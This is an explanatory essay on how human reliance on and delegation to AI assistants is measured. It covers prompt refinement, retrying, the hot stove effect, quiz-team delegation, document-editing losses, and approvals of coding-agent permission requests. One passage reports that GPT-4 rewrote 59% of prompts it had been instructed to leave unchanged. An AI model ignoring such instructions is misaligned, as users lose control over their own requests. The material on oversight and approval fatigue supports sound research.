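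But someone has to supply the probabilities. For Marta's chat, they would need a score for partly right replies, a probability that each reply she never checked was correct, and a model of how each reply depended on the earlier ones and on what she had written. The informed user in Chandra and colleagues' simulations has most of this information, including exactly how the chatbot selects its replies, and can still be misled. Real users and the researchers who study them know far less.

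Analysts must also choose whose probabilities to use. Suppose the five replies in the worked example were really one answer repeated, but the user thinks they are independent. By her own assumptions she should move to 74.3%, although the evidence justifies only 64%. If she stops at 66%, she has updated less than her assumptions imply but more than the evidence justifies. A single ratio cannot distinguish a mistaken view of how the replies are related from a failure to learn from them.

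To separate the two, researchers could extend the hypothetical questions that Biswas and colleagues used to infer the prior weight, and ask users what they would think of the assistant if its next five replies in the same chat were all correct. Someone with a prior weight of 9 who answered 66% would be treating the five replies as about 1.6 independent ones. This would reveal the user's own unit of evidence, but whether that unit is right would still depend on how strongly the assistant's successes and failures cluster within a chat. Jones and colleagues avoided the question by counting each whole chat as a single outcome, which makes the unit clear again but misses anything users learn about the assistant during the chat.

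## How prompt refinement and exploration change what is measured

Counting a whole chat as one outcome settles the number of observations, but a good outcome can still have several causes. If Marta ends up with an accurate cost estimate, the model may be good, she may have described the building well, or she may have asked three times and kept the best reply. Users affect the accuracy they see by rewording their requests, and how much of it they see by choosing what to try and when to stop.

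### A request spread over several messages

Judging a reply requires knowing what the user asked for, and the latest message often contains only part of it. In *The Prompt Is Not the Query*, Tannenbaum (2026) uses the term "request state" for the goals, constraints and corrections that a user has stated across all turns so far. For example, a user might ask for help choosing a light laptop for travel, then add that it should cost under $900 and work well with Linux, and finally write, "Not that one. Which is better?"

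Tannenbaum sorts what users state into nine kinds, among them budget, use case, required attribute, correction and comparison. Comparing the last message with the earlier ones gives two sets:

left in history = kinds that the user stated earlier and did not repeat in the last message

newly added = kinds in the last message that the user had not stated before

The first laptop message gives a use case and an attribute, the second gives a budget and another attribute, and the third gives a correction and a comparison. The third message therefore contains only two of the five kinds of content, and the use case, attributes and budget appear only in the earlier messages. If the assistant now recommends a $1,200 laptop, an evaluator who reads only the third message may count this as a success, but one who knows the request state has to count it as a failure.

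Incomplete last messages are common. Tannenbaum searched 8,133 English conversations for explicit wording such as "budget" or "nearby". Of these, 670 came from a commercial research collection and 7,463 from PRISM, a public data set. In 50.3% of the commercial conversations and 44.8% of the PRISM ones, the last message omitted at least one kind of requirement that the user had stated earlier. The last message contained the full set in about 26% of conversations in each source.

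These percentages reflect the same finding, because the last message contains the full set of requirements exactly when no requirement appears only in earlier messages. The only reason they do not add up to 100 is that the 26% figure excludes conversations in which the search found no requirements. In the commercial collection, 456 conversations had at least one requirement, and in about 337 of those (74%), the last message left something out.

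In almost a fifth of conversations, the last message also added a kind of requirement that the user had not mentioned before. An evaluator can't always solve the problem by choosing a better message. Among conversations with any requirement, 32.2% of the commercial ones and 24.9% of the PRISM ones had no single message that contained every kind of requirement the user gave.

The paper also reports that the last message contained about 36% of the distinct content words the user had written in the session. Message length explains most of this, since about 35% would be expected from drawing the same number of words at random from everything the user wrote. Tannenbaum did not run the same check on the requirements, and a short message has less room for those too. Why the budget is missing from the last message matters little to an evaluator, but the result shouldn't be read as a sign that users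 drift away from what they first wanted.

The search can miss omissions because "light" and "good Linux support" both count as attributes, so a last message that repeated only one of them would seem complete. It can also find omissions that don't matter, since a user who has given up on her budget has no reason to repeat it. Tannenbaum did not rerun any messages without their history, so the data do not show how much the replies would have changed. Tannenbaum works for Aiso, an AI-search company, and the paper recommends that AI-search analysts measure whole sessions, so Aiso may have a commercial interest in the conclusion. But PRISM is public, and the two sources agree closely on most of the figures.

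When a user states a requirement late, it is also unclear what the earlier replies were evidence of. Marta may have known from the start that the number of flats mattered, or the first estimate may have reminded her. In other cases users change their minds, and the transcript alone usually can't show which of these happened. Models can also do worse when instructions arrive over several turns, so how a user spreads out a request can affect the answer as well as its score.

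### Separating the user's skill from the model's

Even a complete request can be well or badly worded. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, describe the quality of an AI output with a simple formula:

quality = 1 − e^(−capacity × skill × effort)

Capacity is how well the model turns prompts into good output, skill is how well the user writes prompts, and effort is the work she puts into them. Capacity and skill lie between 0 and 1, and quality rises towards a ceiling of 1. Because the formula multiplies the three factors, a skilled user with a weak model can get the same results as an unskilled user with a strong one, and neither could tell from her own results how good her model is. For example, with an effort of 3, quality is about 0.70 whether capacity is 0.8 and skill is 0.5 or the other way around.

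Running the same prompts on different models can separate the effect of the model from the effect of the prompts. In December 2023, Jahani and colleagues had 1,893 people try to reproduce a picture by describing it to an image generator. The researchers randomly assigned each person to DALL-E 2, DALL-E 3, or a version of DALL-E 3 in which GPT-4 rewrote their prompts without their knowledge. Everyone wrote at least ten prompts, and the best fifth earned a bonus. Software scored how closely the images resembled the target, averaging over ten images per prompt because the same prompt can produce different images.

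People with DALL-E 3 came closer to the target than people with DALL-E 2, by 0.0164 on the similarity scale, or 0.19 standard deviations. They also wrote prompts that were 24% longer. To see how much of the gain came from the prompts, Jahani and colleagues later ran both groups' prompts on both models. With Q as the average quality for a given model and set of prompts, they split the gain as follows:

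model effect = Q(new model, old prompts) − Q(old model, old prompts)

prompting effect = Q(new model, new prompts) − Q(new model, old prompts)

total gain = model effect + prompting effect

People wrote the old prompts while using DALL-E 2, and other people wrote the new ones while using DALL-E 3. The table gives each combination of prompts and model's advantage over old prompts on the old model. The model effect was 0.0084, or 51% of the gain. The remaining 49% came from how people had adapted their prompts to the better model.

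| | Run on DALL-E 2 | Run on DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts by DALL-E 2 users | 0 | 0.0084 |
| Prompts by DALL-E 3 users | 0.0020 | 0.0164 |

The even split depends on changing the model first and the prompts second. In the reverse order, the prompts account for 0.0020, or 12% of the gain, and the model for the other 88%. Both orders are valid. The published order measures what users lose if they keep their old prompts after an upgrade, and the reverse order measures what they would gain from the new prompts without upgrading. About 0.0060, over a third of the total gain, appears only when the new prompts are used with the new model, so it can't be credited to either alone. Jahani and colleagues make a similar point when they call prompting a complement to the model, but the headline figure of one half is easy to misread as a fixed share attributable to users.

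The figure is also imprecise. The prompting effect has a p-value of 0.024, which implies a standard error of about 0.0035, so the data are compatible with prompting accounting for anywhere from about 6% to 90% of the total gain.

Automatic rewriting erased 58% of the improvement from DALL-E 2 to DALL-E 3. DALL-E 3 users whose prompts GPT-4 rewrote beat the DALL-E 2 group by only 0.0069, apparently because GPT-4 often added details that did not belong in the target picture. An earlier version of the paper by Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2025) reports that GPT-4 also altered 59% of the prompts in the other DALL-E 3 group, although it had been instructed to leave them alone. It changed those prompts less, so the experiment compared heavy rewriting with light rewriting, and the full loss from rewriting in this task may be larger.

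Neither model had memory of earlier attempts. Participants could scroll through their old prompts and pictures, but the generator received only the current prompt, so each prompt had to contain the whole request. The experiment therefore tests refinement separately from history. In a chat, the model receives a second request together with everything before it. If the second answer is better, the cause may be the new wording or the accumulated information, so the 49% may not apply to conversations.

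In a second experiment, in mid-2025, 1,857 people designed a logo from a short brief, and the prompting effect almost disappeared. The model accounted for 92.7% of the gain and the prompts for 7.2%, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Automatic rewriting made no detectable difference. Jahani and colleagues attribute the contrast to the task, since a logo has no fixed target to aim for. That is plausible, but the scoring also changed, with a language model comparing pairs of logos, and participants may have had more practice with such tools by 2025. People using DALL-E 3 again wrote prompts that were about a quarter longer, but with little measurable benefit, so longer prompts in a log are poor evidence of a skilled user.

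The logo experiment used the same two DALL-E models, so it does not test current ones. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* covers newer models, but I would not rely on it here.

That 2025 paper compared prompting styles on three OpenAI models without any human users, so it cannot show how much people adapt. How the gain would divide with late-2026 models is an open question.

People in these experiments also had a reason to keep refining, because they had to write ten prompts and could earn a bonus. In everyday use, people seem to settle quickly into a way of prompting. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, analysed the opening messages of about 140,000 sessions by 7,955 users of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, recorded in 2023 and 2024. They separated what people asked for from how they asked, such as with "please" or "can you". They estimated, from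 curves fitted to the more regular users, that after 20 sessions the average person had made about 14 kinds of request but had used only three or four ways of asking. Users settled on different ways of asking and did not become more alike with practice.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that people stop experimenting because an "okay" answer gives no sign that a better prompt exists. If so, a user learns from experience how accurate the model is when she asks in her own two or three ways, and a colleague with other habits may reach a different but equally honest verdict. But the study looked only at opening messages, so people who always start the same way may still reword their prompts a great deal later in the session.

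A new model may disrupt these habits. When 246 people moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, their first GPT-4 requests differed in wording from their last GPT-3.5 requests more than those last requests differed from one another. Zhu and colleagues interpret this as renewed exploration, but it could also mean that people switched to one new habit, which would produce the same gap.

### Trying again

Suppose an AI is right 60% of the time. A user who can recognise a right answer asks up to three times and stops as soon as she gets one. If the tries are independent, all three fail with a probability of 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%, so she succeeds 93.6% of the time. A user who can't recognise a right answer stays at 60%, because whichever reply she keeps is as likely to be right as any other. (She could do slightly better by comparing the replies. On yes-or-no questions, the majority of three independent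 answers is right 64.8% of the time.)

From the transcripts of the user who recognises right answers, a researcher could calculate three different accuracies.

| What the researcher counts | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Each reply | 60% |
| The share of right replies in each session, averaged over sessions | 75.2% |
| Each session, as a success if it ends with a right answer | 93.6% |

The 60% describes the AI, while the 93.6% describes the AI and the user together. The 75.2% doesn't describe either very well. It is higher than 60% because a session that starts with a right answer ends after one reply with a perfect score, while a session that starts with a wrong answer collects more replies.

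Most users spot some wrong answers and miss others. In the earlier example, 95% of right replies and 80% of wrong ones look plausible. If the user accepts the first plausible reply, on each try she has a 57% chance of accepting a right reply, a 32% chance of accepting a wrong one, and only an 11% chance of asking again. Three tries then give her about a 64% chance of ending up with a right reply, hardly better than one try. Almost all the benefit of trying again comes from recognising errors, and a transcript seldom shows whether she can do that. It shows that she stopped asking, but not whether she was right to be satisfied or was fooled.

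Assuming that tries are independent is also too optimistic for many chats. If the AI misunderstands a question once, it may well do so again, particularly with its first answer still in the history. Under the beta-binomial, a common statistical model in which the AI's chance of success varies from question to question, a correlation of 0.5 between tries lowers the discerning user's success rate from 93.6% to about 78%. With a correlation of 1, she stays at 60% however often she asks. Rewording can help if it removes the cause of the failure, but then the later tries no longer measure the AI's accuracy on the original request.

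### How people decide to rephrase or give up

Real users don't follow a rule of three tries. *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents* (Ramesh, Daneshzand and colleagues, 2026) studied 15 people as they looked up health information with a GPT-4o assistant. Each person worked through two fictional situations, such as having migraines or trouble sleeping, while describing aloud what they were doing.

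Five participants tested the assistant before telling it anything personal. They asked questions they could already answer, such as "what are migraines?", and held back further details if the reply did not match. A count of requests would not show that these were tests, as with Marta's question about boreholes. The tests probably provided only weak evidence, because an easy question is useful mainly when the assistant gets it wrong. If a good health assistant answers such a question correctly 99% of the time and a poor one 95% of the time, a user who thinks there is a 60% chance that hers is good should raise that only to 61% after a correct answer.

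Nine of the 15 users felt that replies sometimes did not fully answer their question, and they were unsure how to reword it. Eight tried several wordings for the same symptom, in one case moving from "heavy head" to "head pressure" to a tight band around the head. They couldn't tell whether a poor reply came from their wording or from the model, so they were often testing their own description as much as the assistant. This is the problem in Jahani and colleagues' formula, from the user's side. A researcher who counts every rephrasing as a failure of the AI assumes a cause that the users themselves couldn't identify.

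Some participants judged their wording by signs that had little to do with medical accuracy. Six looked at whether the response's opening lines restated their question. Six felt they had found the right wording when the assistant followed a formatting instruction, such as to give a short list.

Five people, four of whom had never used such an assistant, said that the replies stayed much the same however they reworded their question. Some participants then asked the assistant to question them instead, and four restarted the conversation because details they had added late seemed to make no difference. Restarting may well be sensible, since it removes the old answers from the history, but it also splits one piece of work into two transcripts. A researcher who treats each transcript as a session would count an abandoned failure and a separate success.

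Four participants had a rule for when to stop, such as when the assistant mentioned medication or tests. Under such a rule, the length of the chat depends on the topic and on how cautious the user is, so a short chat doesn't necessarily mean the answer was good. With 15 people, fictional complaints and one-hour sessions, the study can't establish how common these habits are, and Ramesh and colleagues did not set out to measure whether the replies were correct. The study does show that people rephrase and stop for different reasons, which a simple count of turns would not distinguish.

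### What people never learn after they stop

When people stop using something after a bad start, they also stop learning about it. Denrell and March (2001) named this the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*. A user who gives up on a good assistant after early bad luck keeps her low opinion of it. Continued use soon corrects the opposite mistake, where early good luck makes a bad assistant look good.

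Users again work with the AI that is right 60% of the time. Each user gives it two tasks and learns the results. If both answers are wrong, she stops. Otherwise, she gives it ten more. She estimates its accuracy as the share of the answers she has seen that were right.

| First two answers | How often | What she does next | Average final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| both right | 36% | ten more tasks | 66.7% |
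| one right | 48% | ten more tasks | 58.3% |
| both wrong | 16% | stops | 0% |

The average estimate across all users is 52%, eight points too low, even though each user calculated correctly from the results they saw. If every user saw twelve results, the average would be 60%. Giving feedback on every trial, as Biswas and colleagues did in their experiment, prevents this bias.

The bias can appear even when people don't stop sampling completely. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell (2024) considers a learner who samples something with an average value of zero and a standard deviation of 1. She samples it twice, then ten more times if her average is positive but only once more if it is negative. After a first average of +1, the ten new results dilute her good luck, and her expected final average is 2/12, or about 0.17. After a first average of −1, the single new result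 dilutes her bad luck much less, and her expected final average is −2/3. Over all possible starts, the mean final average is −0.141, and 58.7% of learners end up with a negative average.

Bayesian updating removes only part of the problem. Denrell proves that Bayesian learners' beliefs are correct on average over all the things they might be learning about. But if they sample more when their first impression is good, and both the results and their prior beliefs follow normal distributions, more than half of them end up with estimates below the prior average. The overall average stays correct because a smaller number of high estimates offsets the low ones. Finding that most users underrate an AI therefore would not show that they had reasoned badly.

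There is some evidence that errors make people use AI less. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), people predicted whether an AI tool would succeed at producing diagrams, then bid for the chance to use it to earn a reward. People who had seen one error bid 27 cents on average, compared with 24 cents for three errors and 21 cents for five. Errors on easy tasks did not lower bids detectably more than errors on hard ones. The gradual fall suggests reduced use more than the outright avoidance that Denrell analyses.

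*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) provides weaker support. In some cases, AI advice contradicted something people were nearly sure of and they hardly changed their belief, which suggests they took the advice for an obvious mistake. On the next task, they adjusted their beliefs 10.7% of the time, compared with 22.0% otherwise. Controlling for differences between participants, rounds and the advice itself reduced the gap to 0.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Much of the raw difference probably reflects people who seldom follow advice anyway.

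Selective sampling can also make users too optimistic. A person may keep using the AI but stop checking its answers. Suppose that users check the first two answers, stop checking if both are right, and otherwise check ten more. The average estimate is then 72%, because the 36% of users whose first two answers were right keep an estimate of 100%. Denrell proves that average estimates are too low when a good impression leads to more sampling and too high when it leads to less. Yazan and colleagues found that people who trusted chatbots more were less likely to open other sources, which fits the optimistic case. The falling bids fit the pessimistic one. Some people may abandon a useful assistant while others trust it too much.

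Transcripts of current users would show only part of this. In the table, the users who carried on have an average estimate of 62%, close to the truth, and the people who left account for nearly all of the error. Zhu and colleagues found that people whose first few requests varied more in wording kept using the service longer. Early exploration may have helped them discover what the model could do, or keen users may both explore more and stay longer. To distinguish between these explanations, a researcher would have to vary early exploration, follow everyone afterwards, including those who stop, and test the AI on the tasks they no longer bring to it.

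## What counts as one act of delegation

In a one-shot experiment, the delegation rate is the share of questions that people hand to the AI. A conversation has no fixed number of questions, so the rate depends on what the researcher decides to count.

### Eight turns, four counts

Suppose the board likes Marta's two pages and asks her for a longer report for the residents. She writes it with the assistant in eight turns. The report has 40 sentences, in sections on background, noise, costs and the timetable.

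| Turn | What Marta asks for | What she does with the reply | AI sentences kept unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ideas on what to cover | Reads them and picks four topics herself | 0 |
| 2 | A background section | Reads it and pastes in all 12 sentences | 12 |
| 3 | Facts about noise | Reads them and writes 8 sentences of her own | 0 |
| 4 | A section on costs | Objects that the 10 sentences leave out a grant | 0 |
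| 5 | The same section with the grant | Keeps 8 of 10 sentences and rewrites 2 | 8 |
| 6 | A section on the timetable | Rejects all 10 sentences | 0 |
| 7 | Another attempt at the timetable | Keeps 4 of 10 sentences and rewrites 6 | 4 |
| 8 | Corrected spelling throughout | Sends the report out without rereading it | not counted |

Delegation means letting the AI's result stand, so a strict rule counts only the work that Marta left as it was.

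| Unit | What counts as delegated | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Session | nothing, because she wrote part of the report herself | 0 of 1 (0%) |
| Turn | turns 2 and 8 | 2 of 8 (25%) |
| Subtask (four sections and the spelling) | the background section and the spelling | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| Sentence | AI sentences kept unchanged | 24 of 40 (60%) |

Under a looser rule, where a session counts if she handed over any part of it, the first rate jumps from 0% to 100%.

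The count by turn includes two turns in which Marta only wanted information. If she had asked eight more factual questions, the rate would have halved to 12.5%, although the residents would have received the same report. The count by subtask leaves out such questions and the failed drafts, but it counts the costs section, which is mostly the assistant's, the same as the noise section, which is all hers. Counting sentences shows this difference, but it gives an opening pleasantry the same weight as the sentence giving the size of the grant. It also misses turn 8, when the assistant went through all 40 sentences, including Marta's own, and she changed none of them.

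Error rates also depend on the unit. Suppose one of the 24 adopted sentences gives the wrong amount for the grant. Marta was then overreliant in 4% of the sentences she adopted, 33% of the sections that contain AI text (one of three), and 100% of her sessions. Two papers could correctly report 4% and 33% for the same behaviour.

### Handing over, adopting and consulting

Turns 8, 2 and 1 also differ in kind. In turn 8, Marta hands over the spelling and never looks at the result, so she can go only by her opinion of the assistant. In turn 2, she has read the background section she adopts, so the text itself may have convinced her. In turn 1, she only consults the assistant for ideas. A researcher who asks only whether she relied on the AI could answer yes all three times. The distinction matters for explaining a change in the rate, because users who hand over more work unseen probably think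 better of the AI, while users who adopt more of what they read may simply be getting better drafts.

Researchers seldom observe both kinds of reliance, delegation and adoption, in the same people. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) observed both at two quiz tournaments, where 23 experienced players formed nine teams and picked teammates from 16 AI agents. The 24 matches produced 387 delegation decisions and 1,440 adoption decisions.

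The delegation decisions came from questions that a moderator read aloud, with clues that got easier. Any player, human or AI, could buzz in and answer. A correct answer earned ten points, while a wrong one could lose the team five and shut it out of the question. Teams could mute an AI teammate in advance. If they left it on, they had to accept any answer it gave. The adoption decisions came from bonus questions. The players agreed on an answer, saw their two AI teammates' answers with confidence scores and explanations, and then chose a final answer. A muted AI still made suggestions on these questions, so a team could refuse to delegate to an AI and still consult it.

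On the bonus questions, the players' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. Gor and colleagues report an under-reliance rate of 3.9%, where a team was wrong and did not take a correct AI answer, and an over-reliance rate of 1.7%, where a team gave up a correct answer for a wrong one. In the conference version, these rates are 3.7% and 1.5%.

It is not entirely clear what these are percentages of. By the formal definition, the 3.9% is a share of the cases in which the team was wrong and an AI was right, which make up about 38% of all decisions. But the published totals fit together better if it is a share of all decisions. In that case, teams would have missed about one opportunity in ten, rather than 3.9% of them.

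Teams did much worse when one AI shared their mistake. If they had a wrong answer and one AI agreed with it, they failed to take the other AI's correct answer 64.5% of the time (60.7% in the conference version). Gor and colleagues call this confirmation bias. However, the figure covers only cases where the majority was wrong, which the players couldn't know. When two of three sources agree, sticking with their answer is often sensible. The AIs' confidence scores helped little, since picking the more confident side when players and AIs disagreed was close to guessing. Showing a bias would also require looking at cases where the team and the agreeing AI were right, to see whether teams stuck to shared answers more often than the accuracy of those answers justified.

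Teams seemed to make the opposite error when muting the AI. Eight of the nine teams gained points by muting, but 73% of mutings came later than under an ideal policy and only 18% came earlier. Gor and colleagues read the delay as over-reliance. If they are right, the same people relied too much on the AI when they delegated and too little when they decided what to adopt, and a measure that merges the two would hide both errors. But the ideal policy is set with every question and answer known in advance, so it can mute a bad AI before its first mistake. Real teams usually have to see a mistake first, so even a perfectly rational team would often be late by this standard.

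It is also unclear how to count acts of delegation. A team that leaves an AI on for twenty questions may have decided to do so twenty times, decided once, or never thought about it.

### How far accept-or-reject reaches

Biswas and colleagues defend their yes-or-no measure by extending the comparison with code editors and writing assistants. They argue that even when people refine a piece of work over many steps, each step is a decision to accept or reject something specific that the AI produced.

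Data from programmers partly support this. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which open-source developers worked with coding agents, AI systems that edit files and run commands themselves. Software tracked each line of code the agents wrote, and 59.4% of these lines survived into the version that the developer saved to the project. Developers deleted 29.8% and the agents rewrote 8.1%, which leaves less than 3% that developers rewrote by hand. Developers therefore mostly kept or discarded individual lines. But the agents' rewrites typically followed an objection from the user, so some of the 8.1% were revisions that the user asked for.

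A yes-or-no measure also works for many whole sessions. The agent wrote practically all of the saved code in 41.1% of sessions, the developer wrote all of it in 25.0%, and the remaining third were mixed. But even when the agent wrote practically all of the saved code, developers kept only 65.0% of the lines it had produced. The AI's share of the finished work and the share of its output that people keep are separate quantities. Marta's assistant wrote 60% of the finished sentences, but she kept only 24 of the 52 it drafted, or 46%.

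These developers chose to publish their logs, so they may not be typical. The figures also change quickly. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) reports a surviving share of 44% in an earlier release with 6,000 sessions.

The accept-or-reject defence has two further limits. A programmer may accept a suggestion and delete it five minutes later, so a log of acceptances overstates how much of the AI's work is kept. The tool also determines how large each decision is. An editor that suggests ten lines one at a time records ten decisions, while an editor that suggests the same ten lines together records one. A difference in acceptance rates between the two would reflect their design more than their users' trust.

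### Adopting part of a text

Prose is harder than code, because people reword it. Suppose the assistant writes, "The heat pump will cut heating costs by 30% within two years." Marta could change this in two ways:

- "Residents should see their heating bills fall by 30% in two years."
- "The heat pump will not cut heating costs by 30% within two years."

The version about residents keeps only 5 of the assistant's 12 words but makes the same claim. The other version keeps all 12 words, adds one, and denies the claim. A measure based on wording, such as edit distance, would rate the second version as closer to the assistant's, which is the wrong result if the aim is to find out whose claim the residents will read. Counting unchanged sentences would give both versions a score of zero.

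A user can also adopt a text's overall direction from the assistant. If all the assistant's ideas in turn 1 were about how to install a heat pump, and none about whether to install one, Marta's report may take the installation for granted. Even if she then rewrote every sentence and checked every figure, the most important choice would still have come from the assistant. A researcher would have trouble proving this, because Marta might have taken the installation for granted anyway. The researcher would need to know what Marta thought before she asked the assistant, as in the judge-advisor design.

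Claims are probably the best unit for studying false information, since a claim can be true or false, but sentences make more sense for questions of authorship.

### Reliance on the steps of a task

Another option is to break the task into steps beforehand and measure reliance on the AI at each step. In *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance*, He, Hemmer and colleagues (2025) had 233 people check ten factual claims using Wikipedia documents and advice from an AI that was right on seven of them. Each claim consisted of three smaller facts. For one claim about a trade agreement, people had to verify that the agreement is a treaty, that it extends the trading system to services, and that all members of the World Trade Organization are parties to it.

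Everyone judged each claim, saw the AI's verdict and gave a final answer. One group saw only that verdict. Another also saw the AI's answers on the three smaller facts. The other two groups saw those answers too, but first had to judge the smaller facts themselves, and one of these groups also rated how useful each document was. The table uses the measures of relative reliance that Schemmer and colleagues proposed.

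| Group | Final accuracy | Agreement with AI | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 71% | 80% | 60% | 73% |
| AI's steps shown | 67% | 83% | 54% | 47% |
| Own steps first | 66% | 75% | 48% | 65% |
| Own steps and document ratings | 62% | 72% | 52% | 46% |

Working through the steps did not help overall. The group that saw only the verdict was the most accurate, and the group with the most work was the least accurate. The differences in relative AI reliance could be due to chance. Results for the three misleading claims give little support to He and colleagues' suggestion that the stepwise method helps when the AI's advice is wrong. Average accuracy on those claims was 34.4% for people who did their own steps first and 34.0% for people who saw only the verdict. The stepwise group did much better on a claim about a moth (26% against 9%) but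 much worse on one about a hotel company (15% against 33%).

He and colleagues also introduced two finer measures, both of which they call appropriate reliance. The first is the share of the smaller facts that a person judged correctly, which averaged 73%. The second is how often a person agreed with an expert about how useful a document was, which averaged 64%. But participants judged the smaller facts before they saw the AI's answers to them, so the 73% measures how well people checked facts and is little evidence of whether they relied on the AI. This would also explain why the half of participants who scored higher on this measure did better on the final claims (70% against 58%). Measuring reliance at each step would require asking for a judgment, showing the AI's answer to that step, and asking again.

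The step scores show that a correct final answer is weak evidence that every step was correct. If a person judges each of a claim's three smaller facts correctly 73% of the time, and the judgments are independent, they get all three right on only 39% of claims. Final accuracy in the two stepwise groups was well over 60%, so many correct answers probably followed at least one mistaken step.

### One instruction, many actions

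People in the stepwise experiment saw every step, but users often see only the result, as when Marta sends out the corrected report. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* uses "delegated work" for cases where a user entrusts an AI with a series of changes to a document or file and does little checking between steps.

The notes follow up an experiment in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026), which tested 19 models on real documents from 52 professional fields. Judging edits to such documents normally takes an expert in each field. The experiment avoided this by using pairs of instructions that cancel each other out. In one pair, the model splits an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges the files back into one ledger in date order. A perfect model would return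 the original. Software compared the result with the original, and the model then received its own version, errors included, for the next pair, up to a total of ten pairs, or 20 edits.

After 20 edits, Gemini 3.1 Pro preserved 80.9% of the content, Claude Opus 4.6 73.1% and GPT 5.4 71.5%, so these three lost about a quarter on average. Most models lost almost nothing in Python code, however. Newer models have since replaced all three, and scores were rising fast. GPT-4o, which is 16 months older than GPT 5.4, preserved only 14.7%.

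The pattern of the losses matters more here than their size. Gemini's loss of 19% over 20 edits works out at about 1% per edit, but few edits were anything like that average. Most did little or no damage, and a few did a lot. Across the models, about 80% of the loss came from pairs of edits that cost at least ten points at once. With Gemini, 6.5% of runs had such a failure in the first pair, and 38.1% had one by the tenth. A user who checks the first pair and finds nothing seriously wrong therefore still has about a one-in-three chance of a serious failure later:

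(38.1 − 6.5) ÷ (100 − 6.5) = 34%

The great majority of delegations went well if each pair of edits counts as one delegation, but more than a third went badly wrong at some point if the whole run counts as one.

No human took part in the test. Each edit ran in a fresh session, so a long chat history did not cause the losses. Microsoft notes that commercial products can add checks that the experiment left out, and that the score measures only how much content survived. A user might have been happy with a document that had lost a few details, or might have noticed the damage and had it repaired.

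### Approving, interrupting and letting run

Coding agents give some idea of how often people step in. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for permission before each action by default, though users could switch this off. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

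Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop approving each action and watch for trouble instead. The data fit that explanation, but they also fit others. An agent that doesn't stop for permission gives people more opportunities to interrupt it. People who disliked the tool will also have left long before reaching 750 sessions, so the figures may not show how any one person changes.

More recently, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that users approved 97% of permission requests but rejected 39% of the agent's plans. The approval rate is therefore 97% by action and 61% by plan. The paper also reported that users had switched off permission requests from the start in 25% of interactive sessions. Counting by session would change the result again, because a session with 100 requests would have a 95% chance of containing at least one refusal if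 refusals were independent (1 − 0.97^100). Refusals probably cluster, which would make sessions with no refusals more common.

A high approval rate doesn't by itself show overreliance, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of actions if 99% were harmless. To test whether people really reviewed requests, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one request for permission with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful, and Anthropic published the result to justify replacing most requests with an automatic check. Even so, the fall during a session suggests that people put much less thought into the fiftieth approval than the first.

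Anthropic made the automatic check the default for most of its subscription plans in August 2026, so many sessions no longer contain any approvals to count. A researcher could count the choice of setting as one delegation, but that delegation would cover everything the agent does afterward.

Letting an agent finish is also different from accepting its result. In the sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, developers interrupted the agent in only 4.5% of turns. In another 45.7%, they waited for it to finish and then corrected it, rejected the work or reported that it had failed. Counting only interruptions would therefore make it look as if these developers accepted nearly everything.

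### When was it right to delegate?

All of these rates describe what people did, but they don't show whether people relied on the AI too much or too little. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposes measuring this by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same case, the person's own answer and the AI's answer, and follows whichever answer has the higher expected payoff.

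The comparison uses four scores:

- The baseline is the better of two fixed policies, always following the person or always following the AI.
- The benchmark is the ideal decision-maker's expected score.
- The constrained benchmark is the best score available to someone who follows the AI exactly as often as the real person did when the two disagreed.
- The last is the score the real person achieved.

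The gap between baseline and benchmark is the most that choosing case by case can add, and it serves as the unit for two kinds of loss:

reliance loss = (benchmark − constrained benchmark) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

discrimination loss = (constrained benchmark − actual score) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too seldom. Discrimination loss comes from following it on the wrong cases.

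Anna and Ben, from the judge-advisor example, show the difference. Always following the AI on their 20 questions gives 14 correct answers, so the baseline is 14. They disagreed with the AI on eight questions, and the AI was right on five of those. If we assume for simplicity that an ideal decision-maker could tell which five, they would switch to the AI's answer on those five and score 17, which is the benchmark. Anna and Ben each switched only three times, and the best possible score with three switches is 15.

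| | Actual score | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 13 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Ben | 9 | 2/3 | 2 |

Both followed the AI too seldom, and this lowered their scores equally. Ben scored much lower entirely because he switched on the wrong questions, so telling him to trust the AI more would not address his main problem. These results depend heavily on the assumption that the ideal decision-maker can always tell who is right. If the questions gave no clue to that, the benchmark would fall to 14, the same as the baseline, and neither loss would be defined.

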